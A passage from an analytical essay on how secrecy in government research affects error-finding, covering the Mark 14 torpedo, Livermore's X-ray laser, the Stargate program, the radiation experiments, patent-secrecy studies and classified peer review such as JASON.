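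In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, had a submarine fire torpedoes at a net off Australia. According to HistoryNet, a torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25, and two more the next day ran 8 and 11 feet too deep. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance criticized Lockwood's method. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, the bureau repeated the tests, and on August 1 it acknowledged that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep.

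Correcting the torpedoes' running depth exposed a fault in the magnetic exploder. The torpedoes had been passing so far beneath their targets that nobody could expect the exploder to work. Once they ran closer to the surface, many exploded before reaching the ship. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Where the earth's field is steep, as at Newport, Rhode Island, that signal is strongest almost directly under the keel. Nearer the equator the field lies flatter and the signal is less concentrated, so an exploder that worked off Newport could fail in the tropics.

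American submariners in World War II thought about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance put the figure at no more than 2 percent. Neither could be sure, since an early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, found better evidence in Japanese radio reports that American codebreakers had intercepted. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific commander, ordered the magnetic feature of the torpedoes' detonators turned off on June 24, 1943.

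The submarines then relied on the contact mechanism, which was also faulty. The Mark 14 was much faster than earlier torpedoes, so the shock of a square hit could bend the firing pin's guides and stop the pin from setting off the charge. On July 24 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. The captain brought the last torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes into a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates, while the bureau fired at armor in Chesapeake Bay. Both groups found the same fault, and the exploder was reliable by October.

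#### How much of the failure was due to secrecy

The historians' remark fits the magnetic exploder well. Crews already practiced by firing under their targets, so the fleet would have tested the Mark 6 many times if the Navy had issued it earlier. The secrecy also protected very little, because Britain, Germany and Italy had magnetic exploders before the war.

The depth fault is harder to blame on secrecy. The older Mark 10 torpedo also ran four feet too deep, and the Navy had used it for more than 25 years before warning its crews. The contact mechanism wasn't secret from the fleet, because the Mark 5 used the same one. Newport missed both faults because it trusted a bad instrument and avoided tests that would destroy torpedoes.

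Thrift is the main alternative to secrecy as an explanation for why the Navy ran so few live tests. A torpedo cost about $10,000. If one in ten explodes early, a tester needs 29 live shots to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen once. Those shots would have cost $290,000, twice what the Navy set aside to develop the Mark 14. If the rate were 2 percent, as the bureau estimated, the tester would need 149 shots. But the Navy's budget averaged almost $350 million a year between 1923 and 1934, and by the time of the net tests its Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth over $8 million, with little success. The Navy could have afforded the 29-shot test, and crews who knew about the exploder might have asked for it.

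The German and British navies also had trouble with magnetic exploders, and the German navy had depth and contact problems much like the American ones. This suggests that the technology was difficult and that secrecy was not the only cause of the American failures. Other secret American projects did better. In 1937 the Naval Research Laboratory told the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories everything it knew about radar, and it brought in the Radio Corporation of America the next year. The bureau itself shared secret work on gun control with three companies, but Newport kept nearly everything in-house.

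Some of the misleading evidence came from the fleet. A submarine command report in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Cox adds that some captains secretly turned off the magnetic feature, against orders, and exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using more torpedoes. Although the fleet's numbers supported the bureau's confidence, the bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, rebuked Newport and his own staff because apparently no one had questioned a design that had not been tested realistically. He also ruled that no torpedo device could be adopted until it had been tested in conditions as close to battle as possible.

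### The X-ray laser

The scientists who worked on the X-ray laser never had a test as hard to misread as the one the Navy eventually got from enemy ships. They wanted to surround a nuclear bomb with material that would turn some of the explosion into a beam of X-rays, which could destroy missiles in space. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested the idea underground, and the project became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Only people with the right clearance could see the data.

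Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist and a founder of Livermore, promoted the X-ray laser directly to Reagan's officials. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons design work, thought Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were greatly overstating how close it was to becoming a weapon. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compares what the two men and the laboratory's managers told officials.

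#### The two letters Woodruff did not send

On December 22, 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement," which implied a weaker understanding of the physics, and to explain that nobody yet knew whether the laser could be a weapon.

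The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, so Woodruff held it back. Batzel reasoned that Keyworth, a physicist, had already heard a briefing on the program and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist".

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. By then Livermore had a more ambitious idea, Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as calculations. Teller told Nitze that one laser "the size of an executive desk" might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles flew into its field of view. In his second draft, dated January 31, 1985, Woodruff called a weapon close to that description "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He also estimated that at current funding even the weaker original design, Excalibur, would not reach its brightness goal before the end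 of the century.

Batzel told the auditors he did not dispute Woodruff's technical comments. He objected to Woodruff also discussing funding with Nitze outside the normal budget process, and suggested a meeting instead. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours that February but left nothing in writing. He never corrected the account McFarlane had received, because he assumed Batzel would object to a letter to McFarlane too.

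These limits on criticism within classified research were real, but Woodruff had other ways to reach officials. In January 1984 he had sent Keyworth and others a status report, and he met Keyworth a month later.

#### What the official channel told the government

GAO's auditors also found that Woodruff and the laboratory's managers had made many claims like Teller's. Woodruff's January 1984 report described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." In June 1982, Livermore's program leaders had given a White House panel an expected date for reaching Excalibur's brightness goal, and eight months later they gave the panel a date some years later. Even that date was within the period Teller gave in 1984. Within weeks of Teller's letters, Woodruff included Super-Excalibur's goal in a presentation to a Senate group.

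He seems to have been franker inside the laboratory. An internal draft from early 1985 said it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept," but he sent the Department of Energy a version without that passage.

Teller still went further than the official channel by telling McFarlane that, with moderate support and considerable luck, Super-Excalibur might reach its goal within a few years. The auditors found no official estimate of when that might happen. In February 1986 a House committee asked Batzel about the claim that one laser could stop the whole Soviet missile force, and he answered that no data supported it. He later told the auditors that no data refuted it either.

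Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it at least conceivable that Super-Excalibur would reach its goal within a few years. The disagreement was partly about vocabulary. The auditors asked how close a result had to be to a prediction to count as "quantitative" agreement and found no agreed number. If the scientists had set a threshold before the test, Woodruff and Teller would have had less room to argue about what the result showed.

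The findings weaken the story that one honest manager opposed two men who oversold the work, but they do not vindicate Teller. GAO used the official channel's information as its standard of comparison and did not try to determine whether either side was right. Similar claims from both sides could mean that the claims were sound, or that a laboratory seeking more money was consistently too optimistic with its sponsors. Livermore's estimates for Excalibur assumed budgets it never received.

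The Department of Energy's investigations came to milder conclusions. George Dacey, the president of another weapons laboratory, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as personal opinions. The officials who received the claims told Foster that they had not been misled. Their statements are some evidence in favor of Teller and Wood, but people rarely volunteer that they were fooled, and both investigators came from the same small group of institutions as the people they were judging.

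#### The brightness measurements

In April 1985, Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, on how much energy the laser had produced and how efficiently. His figures came from test results that Livermore later found to be wrong and corrected that summer. Most of the scientists the auditors interviewed thought that Wood's energy figure was technically correct based on the uncorrected data. Woodruff told the auditors that he could not arrange a meeting with Casey to give his own view.

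An intense burst of X-rays affects the instrument that measures it. If the instrument itself glows, for example, an X-ray laser will look brighter than it is. In *Teller's War* (1992), the journalist William Broad traced the doubts about the X-ray laser program's results to beryllium mirrors in the detectors, which could add light of their own. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 1985 that classified reviews had been questioning the results since August 1984.

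Two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Bill Green, asked about the doubts. In response, GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reported that Livermore scientists had themselves questioned the accuracy of some data and that staff had changed some of the equipment. None of the critics the newspaper had named doubted that the laser had worked as a laser. The dispute was over its brightness, which would determine whether it could ever be a weapon.

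The laboratory corrected some of its claims quickly. It briefed the missile defense office on its results in June 1985 and presented revised figures in July. The critics named in the press were participants or cleared peer reviewers, so closed review had found the problem. But the auditors concluded that the instruments had no "design flaw" and said they could not explain why in an unclassified document, so outside physicists could not check that conclusion.

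#### How the dispute became public

Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and in April 1987 filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. A group opposed to the missile defense program released details of the affair later that year, and Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate. Congress therefore received a written comparison of the claims more than four years after Teller's first letter.

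In July 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, told reporters at Livermore that scientists should not air such disagreements publicly if it might damage the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* quoted him as saying the dispute needed to be "fought out inside the lab". Batzel had already settled it there by keeping the corrections out of writing. Woodruff, who still worked at Livermore, said he had noticed subtle attempts to keep information from him.

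Several of the officials who had to judge the laser had no physics training. Most of the outsiders who could have advised them lacked the data, though a few groups, such as the American Physical Society's panel on beam weapons, had special access. The government dropped the project in the early 1990s without building a weapon, so Teller's predictions were never tested. The cancellation does not prove that they were unreasonable in 1984, since the Cold War had ended and money had become scarce.

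### Stargate

American intelligence agencies also paid for more than two decades of research into *remote viewing*, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or hidden object by mental effort alone. The work began in 1972, and its last code name was Stargate. The historian Matthew Connelly reports in *How US Intelligence Agencies Hid Their Most Shameful Experiments* that one contractor, SRI International in California, received $11.3 million.

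Officials had heard strong criticism well before the end. Scientists at the Pentagon's research agency pointed out that the people running the experiments had a financial interest in positive results. In the 1980s the Army asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to assess this kind of research. The council's panel found no scientific justification for believing in such powers. According to Connelly, the Army then ran 50 to 100 more experiments over the next decade.

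In 1995 the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a private research organization, to evaluate the program. The institute asked two outside experts to review the laboratory work. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had worked with the program's researchers and thought well of the evidence. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was a longtime critic of research on psychic powers.

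In a typical remote-viewing experiment, a viewer tried to describe a hidden target picture chosen at random. A judge who did not know the target then ranked five pictures, the target and four decoys, by how well they matched the description. If viewers only guess, the target's rank averages 3. Utts reported that in earlier work at SRI, comprising 154 experiments and more than 26,000 trials of various kinds, chance alone would almost never have produced such good scores. The effect was small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, which would move the average rank among five pictures from 3 to about 2.7.

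Utts concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards of other sciences. Hyman agreed that the scores in the program's recent experiments were too good to be statistical flukes, and he could not point to an obvious flaw that explained them. But a mistake could still have produced them. Hyman objected that the program's director, Edwin May, had served as the judge in the recent remote-viewing experiments. If information about the right answer had leaked to May unnoticed, it could have affected all of the results, and nobody had shown that an independent judge would rank the pictures the same way.

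Hyman also compared a new experimental method to a new computer program, whose bugs appear only after many people have used it. Earlier methods in psychic research had looked sound to their designers and critics, but years of public scrutiny revealed flaws. Much of the Stargate work had not had that scrutiny. Utts thought the agreement between different laboratories already answered this objection. That is a fair reply in general, but it is weaker here because the recent program had inherited its director and some of its viewers from SRI.

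The evaluators could judge the program's usefulness without settling the argument. They found that operational reports were vague and often wrong, and that intelligence officers had never used one to guide an operation. Viewers and managers told them that some reports had been changed to agree with what people already knew about the target. A report edited this way will look accurate to anyone who checks it against the same background information. The CIA ended the program that year.

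Secrecy probably helped the psychic research program survive, because its sponsors could ignore an unfavorable public review and cite secret successes that rivals could not examine. It did not create the belief in psychic powers, which researchers at open universities also studied. Connelly quotes Robert McCrory, a physicist whose laboratory worked with the weapons laboratories, as saying that some classified work would be "laughed off the face of the Earth" if it were declassified.

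Connelly's comparison of two studies from the early 1950s, one British and one American, complicates the case against secrecy. Both tested whether dogs could find buried mines. The British hired Solly Zuckerman, an expert on animal behavior, who prevented handlers from unconsciously guiding the dogs and found no solid evidence that the dogs were reliable. The American army hired J. B. Rhine, a psychic researcher, who convinced himself that the dogs had special powers. The army's follow-up tests gave random results. Both studies were government military research, so the main difference was which researcher officials chose and how carefully he designed the experiment.

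### Radiation experiments on people

Managers in the torpedo, laser and remote-viewing programs mostly believed in their work. In the government's radiation experiments, some officials kept work secret because they expected the public to condemn it.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes it, so they could estimate from urine samples how much plutonium a factory worker had absorbed. They told almost none of the patients what they were receiving. The doctors generally chose people they expected to die soon, but they were sometimes wrong. Albert Stevens, a house painter in California, received plutonium after doctors diagnosed stomach cancer. Surgeons then found that he had an ulcer, and he lived until 1966.

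President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994. Its *Final Report* (1995) covers about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments from 1944 to 1974, many of them harmless studies with radioactive tracers. The committee found that officials had kept some of the work secret because they feared embarrassment, legal liability and public misunderstanding that might harm their programs.

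In 1947, Atomic Energy Commission officials gave written reasons for keeping human experiments secret that had nothing to do with what an enemy could learn. Early that year, a reviewer at the commission warned that releasing a report on the plutonium injections could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit". In April, a colonel on its staff, O. G. Haywood, instructed that no one should release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such documents should be classified Secret.

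Officials kept the work from the people best placed to object, including other doctors and the patients' families. In 1947 the commission's general manager wrote rules that required a patient's consent and some hope of benefit, but the committee found little sign that researchers outside a small circle learned of them.

Officials also used secrecy in court, where such abuses might have been corrected. Connelly describes the death of Harold Blauer, a tennis professional who sought treatment for depression and became a subject in a secret drug experiment at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. Doctors gave him a dose sixteen times stronger than the one before, and he died within thirty minutes. When his family sued, government lawyers threatened witnesses with prosecution under the Espionage Act.

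The radiation experiments received a full inquiry only after patients had been named and an official was willing to open the files. Markey, who had also questioned the X-ray laser, published a congressional report on the experiments in 1986, but it attracted little attention. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, named several of the plutonium patients. Energy secretary Hazel O'Leary then began releasing records, and Clinton set up the committee.

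Radiation researchers were not alone in using secrecy this way. Moynihan quoted Senator John Kerry's remark that many documents on missing soldiers were classified "to hide negative political information, not secrets." Classifying documents for this reason withholds the evidence that a program's critics most need, so anyone judging the program from its public record will tend to think better of it than the whole record would justify.

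### Why readers trust secret reports

Secrecy can also make officials less critical of what they read. Moynihan had guessed this from the neglected Cuban poll. The psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd tested the idea with three experiments on foreign policy decisions in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014).

In the first of three experiments, people who had to recommend a policy gave more weight to information described as secret than to information described as public. The second experiment used documents presented as the work of the State Department and the National Security Council, and varied which ones were described as secret. People judged the information to be of higher quality when they thought it had been secret. Because the text did not change, the label must have caused the difference. In the third experiment, people thought better of others' decisions when those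 decisions were based on secret information.

Readers may have some reason to trust information more when it is secret, since governments spend a great deal to obtain secrets and may protect the best ones most carefully. But false reports can be secret too. This trust is particularly awkward for oversight, because an official who cites secret evidence may gain public approval for a decision that nobody outside can check.

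These experiments used written materials and did not observe intelligence officers at work, and people who read secret reports every day may learn to distrust them. Daniel Ellsberg, who had high clearances at the Pentagon before leaking its history of the Vietnam War, thought that experience had the opposite effect. In *Secrets* (2002) he recalled warning Henry Kissinger in 1968 that new access to highly secret reports would soon make it hard to learn from anyone who lacked it, because Kissinger would keep wondering what that person would say if he knew the same things. Ellsberg was recalling a conversation from more than thirty years earlier and had since become a famous opponent of secrecy. But if he was right, officials with this access would find it hard to learn from outside specialists, even those who could have told them that a secret report was wrong.

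Officials sometimes reject secret information. In 1940 a Japanese informant described a new torpedo to the American naval attaché in Tokyo, and naval intelligence passed on the report as coming from an "impeccable source". According to Cox, the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed it because its staff did not believe Japan could build a better torpedo than theirs. The report was accurate, and torpedoes of this type killed more than 3,100 American sailors.

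## Measured effects of secrecy on research

Historians study the Mark 14 torpedo and the Chernobyl reactor because they failed. Secret projects with an ordinary number of mistakes rarely attract historians, so case histories can't show how much difference secrecy usually makes. Measuring that requires comparing secret work with similar work that was open or was secret for less time. Economists have made such comparisons using patents and scientists whom the First World War cut off from foreign research, but they counted patents, papers and citations, not errors.

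### Wartime patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. After issuing an order, the office stopped examining the application, and the inventor could not appeal and risked prison for telling anyone. By June 1945 it had issued 11,182 of these orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

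In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross used this patent secrecy program to measure how secrecy affected the firms involved and later inventors. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would have made secrecy look better than it was, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Once released, the secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as typical patents of the same class and year.

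Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war and checked whether it changed more at firms with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders. Every firm in this comparison had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order, so all of them had worked on something that interested the military.

To measure the effect on later inventors, Gross relied on the common date when secrecy ended, which meant that an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret inventions with inventions from the same technical class and year that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. The study measured whether any later patent cited each invention, and how the gap between the two groups changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. Examiners supplied most citations in those years, to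 mark closely related earlier work.

The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. The middle column compares a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret with a firm that had almost no secret applications. In the last column, a positive number means that inventions from 1945, which were secret only briefly, did better than inventions from 1940.

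| Owner of the secret invention | Chance that the firm patented in the same field, 1946–1950 | Chance that a later patent cited the invention |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | −27 (−45 to −9) | +3 (−2 to +8) |
| No government research contract | −40 (−61 to −18) | +13 (+4 to +22) |
| Government research contractors | +12 (−21 to +45) | −2 (−9 to +6) |

The firms' retreat lasted, and in 1956–1960 the estimate for all owners was still −25 points. Part of the reason was probably money, because a secrecy order also stopped a firm from selling or licensing its invention, a loss that salaried government scientists do not face. Gross could not be sure whether firms invented less or only stopped applying for patents, although small firms reacted most, which suggests that they invented less.

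The evidence for an effect on later inventors is weaker, since the effect disappears when all owners are counted together. Gross had a good reason to separate the contractors, because they could get permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. Two checks support the finding. Inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, and longer secrecy did not reduce firms' citations of their own inventions, which the orders had never hidden from them. The effect appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded.

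Gross's result for contractors is encouraging for secret projects that let their members share information, because the interval in the last column allows at most a small loss of follow-on work. The orders also worked as officials intended, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents did not spread through other patents and books until 1945.

### Peacetime patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, still in force, extended to peacetime the Patent Office's power to keep inventions secret. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied applications from 1982 to 2000 that the office had made secret and later released. A problem for the study was that nobody can cite an invention while it is secret.

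De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the effect of secrecy on the published patents that secret ones had built on. If a published patent leads to an improvement that the patent office makes secret, other inventors can read the original but not the improvement, so fewer of them may continue the work. The researchers found 505 published patents whose successors had stayed secret for more than three years, and matched them by technical class, year and whether the owner was American with 1,244 patents whose successors had not been secret. The matched patents also had to have received exactly the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order, an average of 2.81 in each group, so the two groups had looked equally promising until then.

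While the secrecy orders lasted, the patents with secret successors received 1.35 fewer citations than the others, a reduction of 41 percent from an average of 3.3 (confidence interval about 27 to 55 percent). A statistical model better suited to small counts estimated the reduction at 29 percent. In both models, the gap was slightly larger five years after the secret patents came out. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also counted later patents with very similar text, whether or not they cited the original, and these fell by about a quarter.

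They tested the method on secrecy orders that had lasted less than a year. These should have had no effect, because the office did not publish patents until it granted them, typically about two years after the application. The estimated effect was close to zero, but over the short time the orders lasted, the test could not rule out a fall of nearly half. Over the longer period, it ruled out a fall of more than about 21 percent, which is better support for the method.

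Citations from defense contractors fell by 27 percent relative to their average, and citations from everyone else fell by 72 percent, which suggests that people outside military research lost the most. The difference is also evidence against another possible explanation for the decline, that inventors in sensitive fields kept inventing but stopped filing patents. Under that explanation, citations from contractors should have fallen the most, because contractors knew the most about secrecy orders. The evidence is not conclusive, since nobody can count inventions that were never filed. The decline was clear among inventors more than 1,000 kilometers from the original patent's owner but too small to detect among those within 100 kilometers, probably because nearby inventors can learn from conversation what others have to read.

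### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War cut off scientists in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies from colleagues in Britain, France and, later, the United States. Foreign journals arrived late, and organizers canceled conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted the other side. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall similarly, so the drop probably happened because scientists hadn't seen the new work, not because they refused to cite it.

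Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on leading research from enemy countries before World War I with fields that had relied on research at home. Among American biochemists, for example, 32 percent of citations of leading work were to research from the enemy side, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent among American biologists. Both groups lived through the war in the same country, so a difference between them is more likely to come from losing access to enemy research.

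After 1914, biochemists' output in leading journals fell by 33 percent relative to biologists', with a wide confidence interval of roughly 9 to 57 percent. The result held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, who had done the most weapons work, and when they accounted for war deaths in each country. Losing access to the most cited 1 percent of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 percent, so hiding a few excellent results could be worse than hiding many ordinary ones.

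This study comes closer than the patent studies to measuring quality. The scientists who lost access to the most foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and fewer papers that introduced new scientific terms. But nominated papers were very rare, about one for every thousand years of scientists' work. Nominations also reflect a paper's importance rather than its accuracy, so a drop in them doesn't show that scientists made more mistakes.

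Classification also differs from the war because scientists in a classified program can still read the open journals, while outsiders can't read the program's work. The war is therefore a better guide to how secrecy affects outsiders when the best work in their field becomes secret, or cleared scientists in separate compartments, than to how it affects a program whose members share everything.

### Finding errors with and without the data

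The closest measurements of error come from open social science, where researchers have rerun the analyses in published papers. In *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026) approximately reproduced 74 percent of results (confidence interval 66 to 80 percent). They counted a result as approximately reproduced if the new effect was within 15 percent of the original or the statistical significance was nearly the same. The rate was 91 percent for papers that had shared both data and code, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

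A link between openness and fewer errors does not show that openness prevents them, since careful researchers may be more willing to share. An attempt to reproduce a paper can also fail because the original files are missing or unclear. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) tested 384 political science studies and found that 29.6 percent of papers were fully reproducible before journals adopted transparency rules, compared with 79.8 percent afterwards. Among papers with accessible files, the figure was 94.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from being able to check papers at all.

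Access to data and code lets outsiders find mistakes that reviewers missed. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, by Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in about a quarter of them, excluding trivial problems such as broken file paths. More than 85 percent of the papers' claims could still be reproduced, which implies that many of the errors made little difference. The later journal version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), found no correlation between the availability of data and whether results survived reasonable changes to the analysis.

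The Center for Open Science reported that data were available for only 24 percent of 600 sampled published papers. A secret laboratory that kept good files and let its own staff check them could do better than much of the published literature at making data available for checking, although fewer people would be able to see the data.

### How far the results carry

The patent studies and the wartime study support the claim that restricting access to research reduces how much other people build on it. They provide little evidence on whether the research is correct. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), a study of how security policy affects international collaboration, acknowledges that publication counts miss classified work, which is a basic reason for this gap.

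Less reuse could still let more errors survive, because people often find a mistake when they try to build on it. If each project that uses a result has a 5 percent chance of exposing a flaw, the detection formula gives a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten projects finds it, but only 26 percent with six projects. The drop from ten projects to six is proportionally close to the loss of citations that de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured, but the 5 percent is a guess, and nobody has measured it for classified research.

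Faults are also easier to notice in inventions than in safety research. Someone who builds a radio from a faulty design will usually notice that it doesn't work, but a mistaken finding that a reactor is safe may go undetected for ten years because the accident that would disprove it is rare. Safety findings therefore depend more on people who set out to check them, and patent citations do not count those people.

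Both patent studies compared released patents, so they also left out the inventions kept secret the longest. Most of the orders Gross studied ended within five years, and those in the later study lasted about four years on average. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), officials could leave orders from the 1950s in place without review until March 1979, and more than 4,000 orders were in force at any time during the previous two decades. Secrecy that lasts for decades might do proportionately more harm, or the harm might level off once outsiders make the same discovery.

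### A direct measurement

Counting errors in declassified reports would show little about the effect of secrecy without a comparison, ideally with unclassified reports from the same laboratories, years and subjects. Specialists would check both kinds with the classification markings removed, because people tend to rate a report more highly when they know it was secret. They would also need the original data, because without it they could find faults in the reasoning but would miss bad measurements.

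Suppose a quarter of the open reports contain an error, as in Brodeur's papers, and 35 percent of the secret ones do. The study would then need about 330 reports of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, it would need about 1,250 of each.

The specialists would miss some errors, as reviewers did in the planted-error experiments, but two teams working separately could estimate how many. If one team found 20 errors, the other found 15 and they had 10 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30, of which both teams would have missed about 5. The true total would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same errors.

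Researchers would then have to search the program's later files for each error to find out whether insiders noticed it and whether the correction reached the people using the report. An error that colleagues fixed within a month does much less harm than one that stayed in use for twenty years. The same search in the open literature would show whether errors were corrected better when research was published.

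Choosing the reports would be the hardest part. Agencies tend to release old and less sensitive material first, and they could hold back reports that embarrass them. Researchers with clearances could avoid this selection bias by drawing a random sample from the classified files and publishing only the totals, but the public would then have to trust another closed review.

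## Substitutes for open review inside classified programs

How far the public can trust a closed review depends on how good the reviewers are, who chooses them, who sets their question and who, if anyone, can keep their answer secret. Secret review of ciphers worked well when the NSA employed most of the experts and wanted the flaws fixed. Most other secret programs have had fewer of the world's specialists on staff, and have relied on rival laboratories, standing groups of outside advisers, classified journals and, occasionally, a professional society whose members received clearances for one study.

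### Rival laboratories

The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia designs the rest, such as fuzes and electronics. The government founded Livermore in 1952 to give Los Alamos a competitor. At first, scientists mostly reviewed the work of colleagues in their own laboratory. Paul Peercy, an engineer who co-chaired a study of peer review at the laboratories, told Congress that review between them grew after Livermore's first three tests failed (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016). He said the designers feared failure because they did not fully understand their materials, so they wanted others to look at a design before they tested it.

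Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, a weapons designer could expect the next test to reveal a serious mistake. Since then the laboratories have judged warheads from computer models, old test data and experiments that stop short of a sustained chain reaction, so they depend much more on reviewers.

*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies report requested by Congress, called peer review at the three laboratories "healthy and robust." It credited reviewers with improving the physics of aging weapons and finding cheaper ways to refurbish them. But outside the largest reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when a review was necessary, who should take part or what to do with the findings, so managers could often decide whether their own work was reviewed. In the dispute over the X-ray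 laser, Livermore's director used that kind of discretion to keep his weapons chief's objections out of writing.

The committee judged procedures and incentives, which is easier than finding out how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Without full tests, some of those mistakes might never be discovered.

The best argument for keeping two weapons design laboratories was that they use different methods. Peercy told the House Armed Services Committee that their computer models give different answers, and that the question is then which one is right. The disagreement reveals an error before anyone knows where it is. If each laboratory's model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, for unrelated reasons, at least one will be wrong on 19 percent, and their answers will nearly always differ on those questions. But if both models inherit a mistake from the same old test data, they will agree, and nobody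 will have a reason to look for it. The two laboratories work for one agency and use one archive of tests, so they should be better at finding each other's mistakes than mistakes that all weapons designers share.

Competition can also hinder review. In the 2000s the NNSA had teams from the two laboratories design rival versions of a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it wanted to be easy to manufacture and safe to certify without a test. Both designs were innovative, but neither team's experts could criticize the other's design before the NNSA and the likely users saw it. The National Academies committee concluded that this had reduced the value of the study and left deep resentment at the laboratories.

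The committee was much more worried about design skills than about review. The laboratories had not held a full competition for the nuclear part of a warhead since 1992, and the committee expected that everyone with hands-on experience of design and testing would be gone within about a decade. It recommended new competitions in which teams build prototypes that never enter the stockpile. If it was right, review will suffer too, because reviewers who have never built a device may find it harder to spot flaws in someone else's.

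### JASON

JASON is a group of academic scientists who have advised the government since 1960. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), it had 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, who met for six weeks each summer in California to answer technical questions from five to ten government agencies. Between half and three-quarters of their studies were classified. The members thought they were most useful in classified science, where small, isolated groups of government scientists work without outside peer review.

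JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and handled its contracts with other sponsors, told the group to admit three particular people. JASON refused because the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office then took over the funding.

Sponsors told Finkbeiner that JASON's independence was useful because an agency's own advisory board may hesitate to reject a technology that doesn't work and politely recommend more research, so the agency's director asks JASON. In one case, JASON concluded that an electric gun for the army could not be made small enough to fit on a tank, and the Pentagon ended the program. When the Pentagon asked JASON to review the classification system, the group reported that the rules were so unwieldy that frustrated troops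 often bypassed them, according to the Washington Times (2004).

These examples come from JASON's members and satisfied customers. The group did not formally track what happened to its advice, and most of its reports went into secret programs, so its members' guess that they had saved the government billions of dollars cannot be checked.

The sponsor also controls whether the report is released. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) described JASON as widely respected for its independence, but in another article FAS reported that the Pentagon had withheld most of an unclassified 60-page report in which JASON complained that independent experts did not critically review the Pentagon's basic research. In January 2015 Steven Aftergood of FAS requested JASON records from the Pentagon. Six years later the Department of Defense (2021) answered that it had found 528 pages and would release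 none of them. The department's JASON program manager made that decision.

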